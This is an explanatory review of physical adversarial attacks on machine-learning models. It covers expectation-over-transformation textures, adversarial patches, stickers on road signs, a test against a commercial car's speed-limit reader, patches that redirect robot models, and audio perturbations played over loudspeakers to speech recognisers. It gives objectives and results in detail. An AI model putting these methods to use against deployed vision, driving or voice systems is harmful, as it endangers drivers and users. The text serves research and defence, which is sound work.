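In simulation, they compared this with changing the colours and shape directly. The direct method reached the target in 99.9% of views on ResNet-101 but in less than 9% on each of ten other classifiers. Their own method reached it in 89.0% of views on ResNet-101 and between 51.5% and 89.1% on the others. The original turtle's texture was also optimised directly against a single network, so it may well have failed on other classifiers. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it used a different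 direct attack.

Perturbations that transferred better were also more visible. With a weak penalty on visible change, Huang and colleagues achieved success rates mostly above 80% across the classifiers, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.5 dB. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the ratio improved to 33.3 dB, but the lowest success rate was just above 30%. They describe the resulting patterns as meaningful textures rather than noise, which fits what Zhou and Firestone found.

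An attacker who works in simulation may not know which software will render the object. *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (2021) found that objects made with one renderer could still fool common classifiers in a different 3D engine. In Huang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-101, success fell from 89.0% in the renderer used for the optimisation to 83.9% in Blender and 60.7% in MeshLab, although they report no significant loss from changing renderers.

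More recent work has targeted models other than image classifiers. *Tex3D* (2026) uses EOT to optimise object textures against vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements.

Attacks on current commercial models do not always require full access, at least with flat images. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports successful black-box attacks on Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. The attack does not involve a printed object seen from many sides, so it does not show that an object like the turtle would fool those models.

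## Patches, stickers and signs in front of real cameras

The attacks described so far could change every pixel of a picture or the whole surface of an object. Someone trying to fool a camera in a street or a kitchen can usually change only a small part of the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign or a printed sheet on a table.

In the linear model described earlier, the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of values it changes. An attacker who can change only 5% of the values has to change each of them 20 times as much for the same effect, unless the weights there are unusually large. A change of 8 levels out of 255 becomes 160, which is easy to see. These attackers therefore limit the area of the perturbation instead of its strength.

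Attackers also have no control over the rest of the picture. The sticker may end up beside a banana or a coffee cup, in the middle of the frame or near its edge. To make it work anywhere, they have to average over scenes and positions as well as views.

### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, extended EOT in this way. They looked for the patch $p$ that solves

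$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ t\sim T,\ l\sim L}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Here $X$ is a collection of photographs, $T$ a distribution of rotations and scalings, and $L$ a distribution of positions. The operator $A$ applies the transformation $t$ to the patch but not to the photograph $x$, then pastes the patch onto $x$ at position $l$, replacing the pixels underneath. The optimisation loop is the same as before, with two more random draws at each step. Averaging over photographs makes the patch universal. The objective has no distance term, although an attacker who wants the patch to resemble a particular picture can add one.

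Brown and colleagues optimised patches for the class "toaster" in three ways: against a single ImageNet classifier, against five together, and against four with the fifth held back for testing. They tested each patch size by pasting the patch at random positions on 400 test photographs. The optimised patches worked far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster pasted the same way. To fool an unseen classifier reliably, a patch had to cover much more of the photograph than an attacker needs to change when both the photograph and the classifier are known. In that case, changing a single pixel can be enough on very small pictures.

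Patch size also determines how far from the camera a patch can work. A patch that spans a quarter of the frame's width and height covers 6.25% of the picture, but only about 1.6% from twice as far away.

In Brown and colleagues' physical demonstration, the classifier VGG-16 labelled a tabletop scene "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed patch was on the table. A phone app with a different classifier was harder to fool, and the patch had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest that one reason is that they had not optimised the colours for printing. They also recommend keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright, so it does not work equally well at every angle.

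"Adversarial Patch" argues that the attack works because a classifier has to give one label to a photograph that may show several things. The classifier learns to pick the most prominent one, and a patch can be more prominent than any real object. The paper predicts that a model that labels each object separately would label a toaster patch as a toaster and the rest of the scene as usual.

### Stickers on road signs

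In the same year, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked one particular kind of object, the road sign. Their perturbation could change only the sign's surface, and they minimised

$$\lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\left[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\right]$$

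The mask $M$ is 1 where the perturbation $\delta$ may change the sign and 0 elsewhere. Each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, and $T_i$ turns and scales the perturbation to match the sign's position in that picture. $J$ is the attack loss for the classifier $f$. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For each colour in the perturbation, NPS multiplies together its distances to all the printable colours, so a colour that matches one of them adds nothing to the score.

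Some of the pictures $x_i$ were real photographs of signs, taken at different distances and angles and in different light. The others were versions that software had cropped, brightened or warped.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two small classifiers that they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN recognised American stop signs and German signs of other kinds with 95.7% accuracy. In the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. They counted a position only if the classifier recognised the unaltered sign from there. In the drive-by test, they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target label.

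| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary positions, of 15 | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 | 100% |
| Poster of a right-turn sign, arrow altered | LISA-CNN | 11 | – |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 10 | – |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 12 | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues tested angles above 30 degrees only from 5 feet away, so the 15 positions do not cover distance and angle evenly. Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. For the sign with the art stickers, viewed from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the target a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

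The more serious limitation is that they cropped every picture by hand to match the pictures used in the optimisation, so the sign filled the classifier's input in much the same way at every distance. When they used random crops that still contained most of the sign, the art stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers were still wrong 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

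The method also worked on household objects at shorter distances. A sticker made Inception v3 label a microwave as a phone from 9 of 10 positions, and another made it label a mug as a cash machine from 10 of 14.

### Photographs or simulated transformations

Athalye and colleagues used only simulated transformations for the turtle. Eykholt and colleagues objected that simulation can miss subtle physical effects. But they did not compare the same attack with and without photographs, so their success rates do not show how much the photographs helped.

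Photographs record glare, haze and the camera's own processing in realistic combinations, so nobody has to model them. But the photographs show the unaltered sign, and software adds the perturbation afterwards, so the sticker's gloss and the printer's colour errors are missing. This is why the objective needs a separate term for printing. The set of photographs is also limited, so the optimisation can overfit to it. How often each distance and angle appears depends on the photographer's choices.

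An attacker can simulate as many new views as they want, with known probabilities. An earlier method for road signs drew a fixed set of transformations before the optimisation began. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) compared this with drawing new transformations at every step, and found that batches of 32 then gave results similar to batches of 256. Over 3,000 steps, a batch size of 32 gives 96,000 different transformations.

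They also changed how the simulation altered brightness. The earlier method added the same number to all three colour channels, which they considered a poor model of outdoor light, so they multiplied the brightness of each pixel instead. The choice between photographs and simulation therefore depends partly on how good the simulation is. An attacker can also optimise in simulation and test on photographs. This makes the test more realistic, and the attack can't overfit to the photographs because it wasn't optimised on them.

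### What a detector adds

The classifiers in these experiments received images already cropped to the sign. A detector receives the whole frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. It normally evaluates many overlapping candidate boxes around an object before it reports one.

To hide a sign, the attacker has to push every candidate box below the detector's confidence threshold, because the detector reports the sign if even one box stays above it. Suppose 20 boxes cover the sign and the attack has a 95% chance of suppressing each one. If the boxes were independent, it would suppress all 20 only 36% of the time. Overlapping boxes contain nearly the same pixels, so the true figure would be higher, but still below 95%. Each box works like a slightly different crop, and the attacker has to average over these crops too. Averaging can again hide a rare failure,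 since the mean confidence may be low while one box remains above the threshold.

Distance also matters more, because nobody enlarges the sign before the detector sees it. A sign is eight times as wide in the frame at 5 feet as at 40 feet, and covers 64 times the area. From far away, the camera captures only the coarsest parts of the perturbation. Even so, Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method fooled the detector YOLO without manual cropping.

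A moving car's camera also captures the sign in many frames, and Lu and colleagues expected a majority vote over the frames to correct occasional errors. Voting protects against an attack that fails in most frames, but it strengthens one that succeeds in most. With 11 independent frames, an attack that succeeds in 30% of frames wins the vote 8% of the time, one that succeeds in 60% wins 75% of the time, and one that succeeds in 85% almost always wins. Real frames are not independent because neighbouring ones look alike, so voting changes the odds less than these figures suggest.

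### From a classifier to a car

Morgulis and colleagues tested a commercial system that reads speed-limit signs, in a car driven on a closed track. Because they could see only its final reading, they optimised altered signs against their own classifiers and relied on the perturbations transferring to the commercial system.

Before printing any signs, Morgulis and colleagues showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and photographed them from different angles and distances. They ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used in the optimisation. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views from which it read the unaltered sign correctly, and the researchers chose by hand which of these to print. They could not use the car's own system for this screening because it works only while the car is moving.

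On the track, they drove past the printed signs over several laps, at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour and in changing daylight. The system reacted to an altered sign in one of four ways:

| Reaction | Counted as |
|---|---|
| It read the original speed limit | Failure |
| It read the target speed limit | Success |
| It did not react | Failure |
| It froze for about a minute | Success |

Around 40% of the printed signs succeeded. This figure includes signs that froze the system, so the rate of targeted misreadings was lower. It excludes signs that the system ignored, although missing a speed limit could matter to a car that depends on it. The recording, taken from the car's internal network, shows what the system read but not how a car would have driven in response.

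The 40% also applies only to signs that had passed the screening. If Morgulis and colleagues had printed all 100 of those signs and the same share had worked, 40 of the 1,500 candidates would have worked, or less than 3%. Some of the rejected signs might have worked too, so the true yield is unknown. Before the experiment, the team had expected fewer than 5% of the attacks to transfer.

The signs that worked did so in almost every lap, so the outcome depended mainly on the sign and much less on the speed, the light or the car's position in the lane. This suggests that the simulated views had prepared the successful signs well for the track, and that the main difficulty was transfer to an unknown system.

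### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion about the whole field in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that EOT and differentiable rendering now handle changes of view and light fairly well, and that transfer to unknown models has become the main obstacle. They add that flat patches often fail when viewed from many directions, which has led researchers to optimise textures for whole vehicles. However, recent papers on flat patches give mixed evidence that even these physical problems are solved.

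In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to make altered signs less noticeable. Earlier patches often covered the digits or the arrow, where drivers look first. Ji and colleagues confined the patch to the edge of the sign and penalised differences in colour, texture and fine detail between the patch and the sign. They report success rates of up to 90%. They also report that printed patches remained effective at various distances and angles. The effectiveness of an edge patch depends on how tightly the system crops the sign, so tests should vary the crop.

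In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch, AdvAD, against two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They adjusted each detector's weight during optimisation and randomly blanked out parts of the patch so that its effect did not depend on any one area. The table shows mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The photographs came from MS-COCO, a standard collection for testing detectors.

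| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD (not used in the optimisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.8% | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Best earlier attack | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| AdvAD | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

Any patch hides part of the object, so the white patch serves as a control. AdvAD lowered the score on the unseen detector by 20 points more than the white patch did, so the pattern itself transfers. The adaptive weights contributed little, since removing them raised the score on each detector by less than half a point.

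For the physical tests, Zhu and colleagues printed the patches and filmed them on vehicles outdoors and near people indoors. They describe the success rates as consistently high but give neither a rate nor a number of trials. They provide only example pictures, which show that the printed patch can work.

In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language-action models that produce an intermediate plan, such as a box around the object to pick up, before moving the robot. Their patch, which can look like a tablecloth, redirects the plan to a different object while the user's instruction stays the same. In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's task in 75.8% of runs on one model, 48.1% on a second and 33.7% on a third. With random noise in place of the patch, the average was 1.6%.

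The physical tests used the model that had been easiest to fool in simulation. When nothing lay on the patch, it redirected the robot's plan at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5. A robot plans repeatedly during one movement, so the patch has to keep working as the scene changes. For example, if a patch has an 80% chance of redirecting each of five independent steps, it redirects all five only 33% of the time.

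When objects covered parts of the patch, one version succeeded in 19 of 50 trials and a less conspicuous version in 17 of 50. The difference between them could easily be due to chance. So could their difference from the uncovered patch, which succeeded in 5 of 15 trials, a result compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 58%. All three results are far below the 75.8% from simulation, although the simulation included more tasks.

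*TRAP* also describes a possible defence that checks whether the plan matches the instruction. Depending on the model, the check rejected 87% to 93% of attacks, but it also rejected 13% to 23% of harmless runs, which would make a robot hard to use.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much less successful an attack can be on photographs when it isn't optimised for a camera. Its black-box attack covers about 1% to 2% of a picture with thin coloured rectangles. It tries rectangles at random and keeps those that most reduce the model's confidence. In a preliminary test, Gupta and colleagues photographed the altered pictures with a phone from 20 centimetres, without tilting the phone. The success rate fell from 99% on the digital files to 46% on the photographs. The success rate of IMPACT, another black-box attack that uses irregular patches, fell from 85% to 52%.

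The rectangles in the main untargeted experiments were one or two pixels wide, so a slight blur or misalignment in the camera may weaken them. Gupta and colleagues report no error rate for photographs of unaltered pictures, so some of the 46% may be ordinary camera errors of the kind Kurakin and colleagues measured on clean prints. The stronger digital attack did slightly worse than the weaker one on the photographs. Gupta and colleagues do not say how many pictures they photographed, so this reversal could be chance, but it is a reason not to infer a physical ranking from digital success rates.

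## What happens to a sound between the file and the recogniser

A spoken command reaches a speech recogniser through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, and often through software that resamples or compresses the recording. To apply EOT to sound, an attacker needs a formula or a program for each of these steps.

### From waveform to text

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. Each measurement is a sample, the list of samples is the waveform, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate. Speech recognisers commonly use 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), stored as whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, so four seconds of speech is a list of 64,000 numbers. A recording can only represent frequencies below half its sampling rate, which is 8 kHz here, because representing a wave takes more than two samples per cycle.

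Most recognisers first cut the waveform into short, often overlapping frames. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of each frequency in a frame and its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave starts. The result is the short-time spectrum. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, a frame of 320 samples lasts 20 milliseconds and separates frequencies about 50 Hz apart. Longer frames separate frequencies more finely but blur the timing.

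*WaveGuard* (2021) describes how software turns this spectrum into the features that many recognisers use. The software discards the phase, merges the frequencies into fewer bands and takes the logarithm of the strength in each band. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing with narrow bands at low frequencies and wide ones at high frequencies. Some recognisers compress the result into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a short list of numbers describing the overall shape of the spectrum.

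DeepSpeech, a recogniser with an open-source version from Mozilla, processes 50 frames a second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. To read off the text, software merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks. With three frames and "-" for the blank, the sequences "hhi", "hii", "-hi", "h-i" and "hi-" all become "hi". The probability of a phrase is the sum over all the sequences that produce it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

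$$L=-\log\sum_{\pi}\prod_i P_i(\pi_i)$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the sequences that produce the target phrase, and $P_i(\pi_i)$ is the probability of the character $\pi_i$ in frame $i$. This is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. It lets the attacker choose a phrase without deciding when each letter should occur.

The gradient can pass from this loss back to the waveform because the Fourier transform and the merging into bands are weighted sums, and the logarithm is smooth for any strength above zero. A sample that lies in two overlapping frames receives a gradient from both. The logarithm also makes quiet bands more sensitive than loud ones to the same change in strength. Adding 1 to a strength of 10 raises its natural logarithm by 0.095, but adding 1 to a strength of 1,000 raises it by only 0.001.

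### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this gradient to make DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as phrases of their choice. They took 100 clips from Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech, and chose ten wrong phrases at random for each. They minimised the CTC loss and the size of the perturbation together, with a cap on the perturbation's loudest sample. Each time the attack succeeded, they lowered the cap and continued.

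The attack counted as successful only if the transcription matched the target exactly, and it succeeded for every pair of clip and phrase. On average, the perturbation's loudest sample was 31 decibels (dB) below the original clip's. Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, so this is about 2.8% of the original's peak. In 95% of cases, the perturbation's peak was between about 0.6% and 18% of the original's.

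A single gradient step, which is enough to change the panda's label to "gibbon", could cause transcription errors but not produce a chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the MFCC calculation and the recogniser's recurrent layers, which make the loss strongly non-linear.

The examples were also fragile, and random noise too faint to disturb the recognition of normal speech removed the target phrase. Carlini and Wagner used EOT to make an example that survived noise at −30 dB, but its perturbation was about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. To survive MP3 compression, the perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder, or between five and six times the amplitude. None of their examples worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Carlini and Wagner had not included a loudspeaker or a room in the optimisation, and they expected later work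 to solve the problem.

### Loudspeakers and microphones

Loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies more strongly than others, and very low and very high ones hardly at all. A band-pass filter is a simple model of this. It keeps the frequencies between two limits and removes the rest.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, kept only the part of the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. They note that ordinary equipment cuts sounds outside the audible range of 20 to 20,000 Hz, but they chose this much narrower band because it gave less distortion in their trials. They filtered only the perturbation, not the original sound, so the filter does more to restrict which frequencies the attacker can add than to simulate a loudspeaker.

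*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) filters the whole sound to between 50 and 8,000 Hz, once to model the loudspeaker and once to model the microphone. Audio sampled at 16 kHz contains nothing above 8,000 Hz, so at that rate the filter removes only the deepest bass. A small loudspeaker loses much more, so a better model would use the loudspeaker's measured response.

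### Echo as convolution

In a room, sound reaches the microphone directly and also by way of the walls, floor, ceiling and furniture. Each reflection is a delayed, weaker copy. The room impulse response $h$ lists the strength of the copy that arrives after each delay, which is also the recording that a single click would produce. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, write the recorded sound as a convolution of the original with this response:

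$$x_h(n)=\sum_{m} x(m)\,h(n-m)$$

Sample $n$ of the recording is a weighted sum of the original sample and earlier ones. The impulse response (1, 0.8), for example, means that the direct sound arrives at full strength and one echo follows a sample later at 80%. It changes two perturbations of equal size in opposite ways:

| Perturbation | Direct sound | Echo | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1, 0 | 0, 0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8 | 1, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.8 |
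| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 0.8 |

The echo nearly cancels the middle of the alternating perturbation and almost doubles the middle of the constant one.

An echo arrives after the direct sound, and the delay determines which frequencies it weakens. Suppose an echo is 80% as strong as the direct sound and travels 1.7 metres further, which delays it by about 5 milliseconds. A steady tone of 1,700 Hz then arrives half a cycle out of step with its echo and drops to 20% of its direct strength. If someone moves the microphone so that the echo's extra distance grows by 10 centimetres, the two fall into step and the tone rises to 180%. Any frequency can be weakened at some positions, so averaging over many positions should favour a perturbation that doesn't rely on a single frequency.

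Convolution is linear, so its gradient can be computed exactly. The derivative of recorded sample $n$ with respect to original sample $m$ is $h(n-m)$. With the impulse response (1, 0.8), each original sample receives the full gradient from the recorded sample at the same position and 80% of the gradient from the next one. Schönherr and colleagues added the convolution as an extra layer in front of the neural network in Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, and drew a new impulse response every ten gradient steps.

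### Measured and simulated rooms

An engineer can measure an impulse response by recording a sharp click, such as a balloon popping. A click is so short that it carries little energy, so engineers often play a tone that sweeps slowly from low to high frequencies instead. Because they know what they played, they can calculate from the recording what a click would have sounded like. Yakura and Sakuma collected 615 recorded impulse responses from databases built for research on removing echo from speech.

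Simulation gives as many rooms as the attacker wants. The standard technique is the image-source method, which Allen and Berkley published in 1979. It treats every wall as a mirror. A sound that bounces off a wall once travels as far as it would in a straight line from a mirror image of the loudspeaker behind that wall. A rectangular room has six such images for single reflections, and mirroring the images again gives the paths with two or more. Scheibler, Bezzam and Dokmanić (2017), in *Pyroomacoustics*, a software package for such simulations, give the impulse response as

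$$h(n)=\sum_{s}\frac{(1-\alpha)^{g(s)}}{4\pi d_s}\,\delta\!\left(n-\frac{F d_s}{c}\right)$$

The sum runs over the loudspeaker and all its images, and $d_s$ is the distance from source $s$ to the microphone. The sound bounces $g(s)$ times, and each bounce removes a share $\alpha$ of its amplitude. $F$ is the sampling rate and $c$ the speed of sound. The function $\delta$ is a short pulse that places each copy at the right delay.

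For example, suppose the loudspeaker and microphone are 2 metres apart and each is 1.5 metres from the same wall. The loudspeaker's mirror image is 1.5 metres behind the wall, so the reflected path is $\sqrt{2^2+3^2}\approx3.6$ metres long. If sound travels at 340 metres per second and the sampling rate is 16 kHz, the direct sound arrives after 94 samples and the reflection after 170. If the wall reduces the sound's amplitude by 30%, the reflection has 0.7 × 2/3.6 ≈ 39% of the direct sound's amplitude.

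Scheibler and colleagues note that the method is accurate only when the wavelength is small compared with the reflecting surfaces. A 100 Hz tone has a wavelength of 3.4 metres, as long as a wall in a small room. The method also assumes that a wall absorbs all frequencies equally, but a curtain absorbs high frequencies much better than low ones. The 2017 version of the package treated loudspeakers and microphones as equally sensitive in every direction, so it could not simulate the effect of turning a loudspeaker away from the microphone.

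Schönherr and colleagues describe a room by ten random numbers: its length, width and height, three coordinates each for the loudspeaker and the microphone, and the reverberation time. The reverberation time is how long the sound level takes to fall by 60 dB, or to a thousandth of its amplitude. They drew lengths and widths from 2 to 15 metres, heights from 2 to 5 metres and reverberation times up to one second.

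In a larger room, the reflections generally arrive later and further apart. The positions of the loudspeaker and microphone set the exact delays and the balance between direct and reflected sound, because the direct sound weakens with distance while the late echoes are about equally loud throughout the room. The reverberation time, which depends on the room's size and how much its surfaces absorb, determines how long the echoes last. In a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, the word error rate of Schönherr and colleagues' examples, measured against the target phrase, was 33% at a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds and 69% at 0.65 seconds.

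### Background noise

The microphone also picks up other sounds and adds electrical noise of its own. Yakura and Sakuma model both as white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies on average. Together with their filter and the impulse responses, this gives the objective

$$\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{h,w}\left[L\big(h*(x+B(v))+w\big)+\epsilon\lVert v\rVert\right]$$

where $v$ is the perturbation, $B$ the band-pass filter, $*$ convolution, $w$ the noise, $L$ the recogniser's loss and $\epsilon$ the weight of the penalty on loudness. The playback equipment adds noise too, before the room changes the sound. Yakura and Sakuma left that out because the optimisation was easier without it. A voice or a passing car is not white noise, so a tester should use recordings of real background sounds as well.

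### Time offset

A recogniser that listens continuously may start a frame at any point in the attacker's sound. Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* by putting up to 800 samples of silence, a twentieth of a second, before each of four examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method. DeepSpeech transcribed the original examples exactly as the target phrase, but after the silence was added, its transcriptions differed from the target by up to about 30 single-character edits.

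The errors disappeared again at 320 and 640 samples. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, so a delay of exactly one or two frames splits the audio at the same points as before. An attacker can't time a sound this precisely in practice. One sample lasts 62.5 microseconds, and moving the loudspeaker 2.1 centimetres further away delays the sound by that much.

Dörr and colleagues applied EOT to the offset. At each step they drew a random number $R$ from 1 to 320, then put $320-R$ samples of silence before the sound and $R$ after it. Over 1,000 steps, an attacker can expect to draw 306 of the 320 possible offsets. Three of the four new examples gave the exact target phrase at every offset tested, and the fourth was wrong by at most one character.

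Simulated rooms already provide some of this variation, because the distance to the microphone changes from room to room. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) optimised examples for simulated rooms in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Dörr and colleagues found that the examples with louder perturbations tolerated offsets fairly well, but those with perturbations that were hard to hear did less well.

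Protopopov left out one transformation at a time and played each resulting example aloud ten times. With all the transformations included, 13% of the speech sounds in the transcription were wrong. The error rate was 20% without the device filter, 55% without time shifts and 94% without simulated rooms. Each figure comes from a single sound file, but the error rates followed the same order in a second set of examples.

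### Resampling

Resampling changes the number of samples per second. A telephone system might convert a 16 kHz recording to 8 kHz, which can represent only frequencies below 4 kHz. If part of the perturbation is a 7 kHz tone, the system filters it out before discarding every second sample. Converting the file back to 16 kHz restores the number of samples but not the tone.

Software that skips the filter can move the perturbation to a frequency the attacker did not choose. For example, a 7 kHz tone sampled 8,000 times a second gives the same values as a 1 kHz tone. The attacker therefore has to consider the resampling method as well as the new rate, as with resizing a picture. Resampling is linear and has exact gradients with or without the filter.

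### Compression

MP3, AAC and Opus save space by storing an approximation of a sound that is least precise where listeners are least likely to notice. These formats round numbers, which blocks the gradient as JPEG compression does. Carlini and Wagner got past MP3 compression by treating it as the identity function when computing the gradient.

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Opus codec removes much of an ordinary waveform perturbation by discarding high frequencies, but concludes that compression is not a reliable defence.

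Neural codecs use trained networks for the same task. An encoder turns the sound into a series of vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. Each further codebook approximates the error left by the previous ones. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, placed several codecs in front of small versions of two widely used recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The attack was untargeted, did not take the codec into account, and could change each sample by up to 0.1% of the maximum amplitude. The table gives word error rates measured against what the speaker actually said.

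| Sound | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Altered, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Altered, MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Altered, Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Altered, EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Altered, DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Altered, Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs removed most of the damage. Prescott and colleagues ran MP3 at 8 kilobits per second and Opus at 4.5, far below the usual rates for music. Both halved Whisper's error rate but raised wav2vec 2.0's, probably because such strong compression harms the speech itself.

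They then attacked the codec and recogniser together, using the identity as the codec's gradient. Whisper's error rate behind EnCodec was only 7.1%, even though the perturbation could be five times as large. An attacker who knows about the codec should not do worse than one who ignores it, so the low error rate suggests a poor gradient rather than a strong defence. Prescott and colleagues also tried a better stand-in, which replaces the nearest codebook entry with an average of all entries, weighted towards the nearest. This attack raised the error rate substantially when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had seemed best against the attack that ignored the codec, but that advantage largely disappeared.

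### How far the comparison with images goes

Many transformations of sound have a counterpart in images:

| Image | Sound | Common effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Time offset | Shifts the perturbation relative to the model's input grid | A crop removes pixels, while added silence removes nothing |
| Resize | Resampling | Removes fine detail | Resizing can change an object's apparent size, while resampling keeps pitch and duration |
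| Viewpoint | Position in the room | Turns one object or sound into many different inputs | A viewpoint hides part of the object, while the microphone picks up the whole sound |
| Printer colour error | Loudspeaker response | Reproduces some values too weakly or too strongly | A printer alters colours point by point, while a loudspeaker alters frequencies, which extend over many samples |

The time offset is more like cropping an image than rotating it, because a crop also shifts the content without turning it. Dörr and colleagues compare the offset to rotation.

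The comparison with images works least well for echo. A pixel in a rotated picture depends on only a few neighbouring pixels of the original, whereas a sample recorded in a room depends on thousands of earlier samples. Schönherr and colleagues used impulse responses of up to 8,192 samples. The perturbation therefore overlaps with its own echoes and with those of the original speech. The nearest equivalent in pictures would be a multiple exposure.

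In a room with a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, echoes lose only about 3 dB over a 20-millisecond frame, so they still have about 72% of their amplitude in the next one. A change that helps make the recogniser output one intended letter can therefore spoil the letters after it. A targeted attack on speech needs every character to be right, whereas an image attack needs only one label. If each character in a 20-character phrase independently had a 98% chance of being recognised as intended after being played in the room, the whole phrase would come out right only 67% of the time.

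## Attacks on speech recognisers played through loudspeakers

*CommanderSong* (2018) hid spoken commands in songs so that a recogniser would obey a command while people nearby heard music. It reports that the songs worked over the air, meaning through a loudspeaker and a microphone. The main target was Kaldi, but the attack also transferred to the commercial recogniser iFLYTEK and could spread by radio and YouTube. Schönherr and colleagues call the over-the-air test very limited because the attack had to be adjusted to the particular loudspeaker and recording device.

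The perturbation was also loud. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the original sound divided by the power of the perturbation, expressed in decibels, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Yakura and Sakuma report an SNR below 2 dB for the songs in every over-the-air case, so the perturbation had more than 63% of the song's power.

### Six examples in one meeting room

Yakura and Sakuma attacked DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner's examples had failed to fool over the air. They optimised each perturbation with the band-pass filter, the 615 recorded impulse responses and the white noise described earlier. They aimed to make DeepSpeech transcribe two four-second music clips, one from a Bach cello suite and one from an Owl City pop song, as "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google".

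They played the results in a meeting room, with the loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone. They also broadcast them by FM to a portable radio in the same room and recorded the radio's sound. They played each example ten times by each route, and counted a play as a success only if DeepSpeech returned the exact phrase. The table gives the quietest perturbation that succeeded in all ten plays by both routes, and the quietest that succeeded in at least five of the ten by both. The percentages are the perturbation's power relative to the music's.

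| Clip | Phrase | SNR, 10 of 10 plays | Relative power | SNR, at least 5 of 10 | Relative power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | hello world | 9.3 dB | 12% | 11.9 dB | 6% |
| Bach | open the door | 5.3 dB | 30% | 6.6 dB | 22% |
| Bach | ok google | 0.2 dB | 95% | 4.2 dB | 38% |
| Owl City | hello world | 11.8 dB | 7% | 12.2 dB | 6% |
| Owl City | open the door | 13.4 dB | 5% | 14.6 dB | 3% |
| Owl City | ok google | 2.6 dB | 55% | 8.7 dB | 13% |

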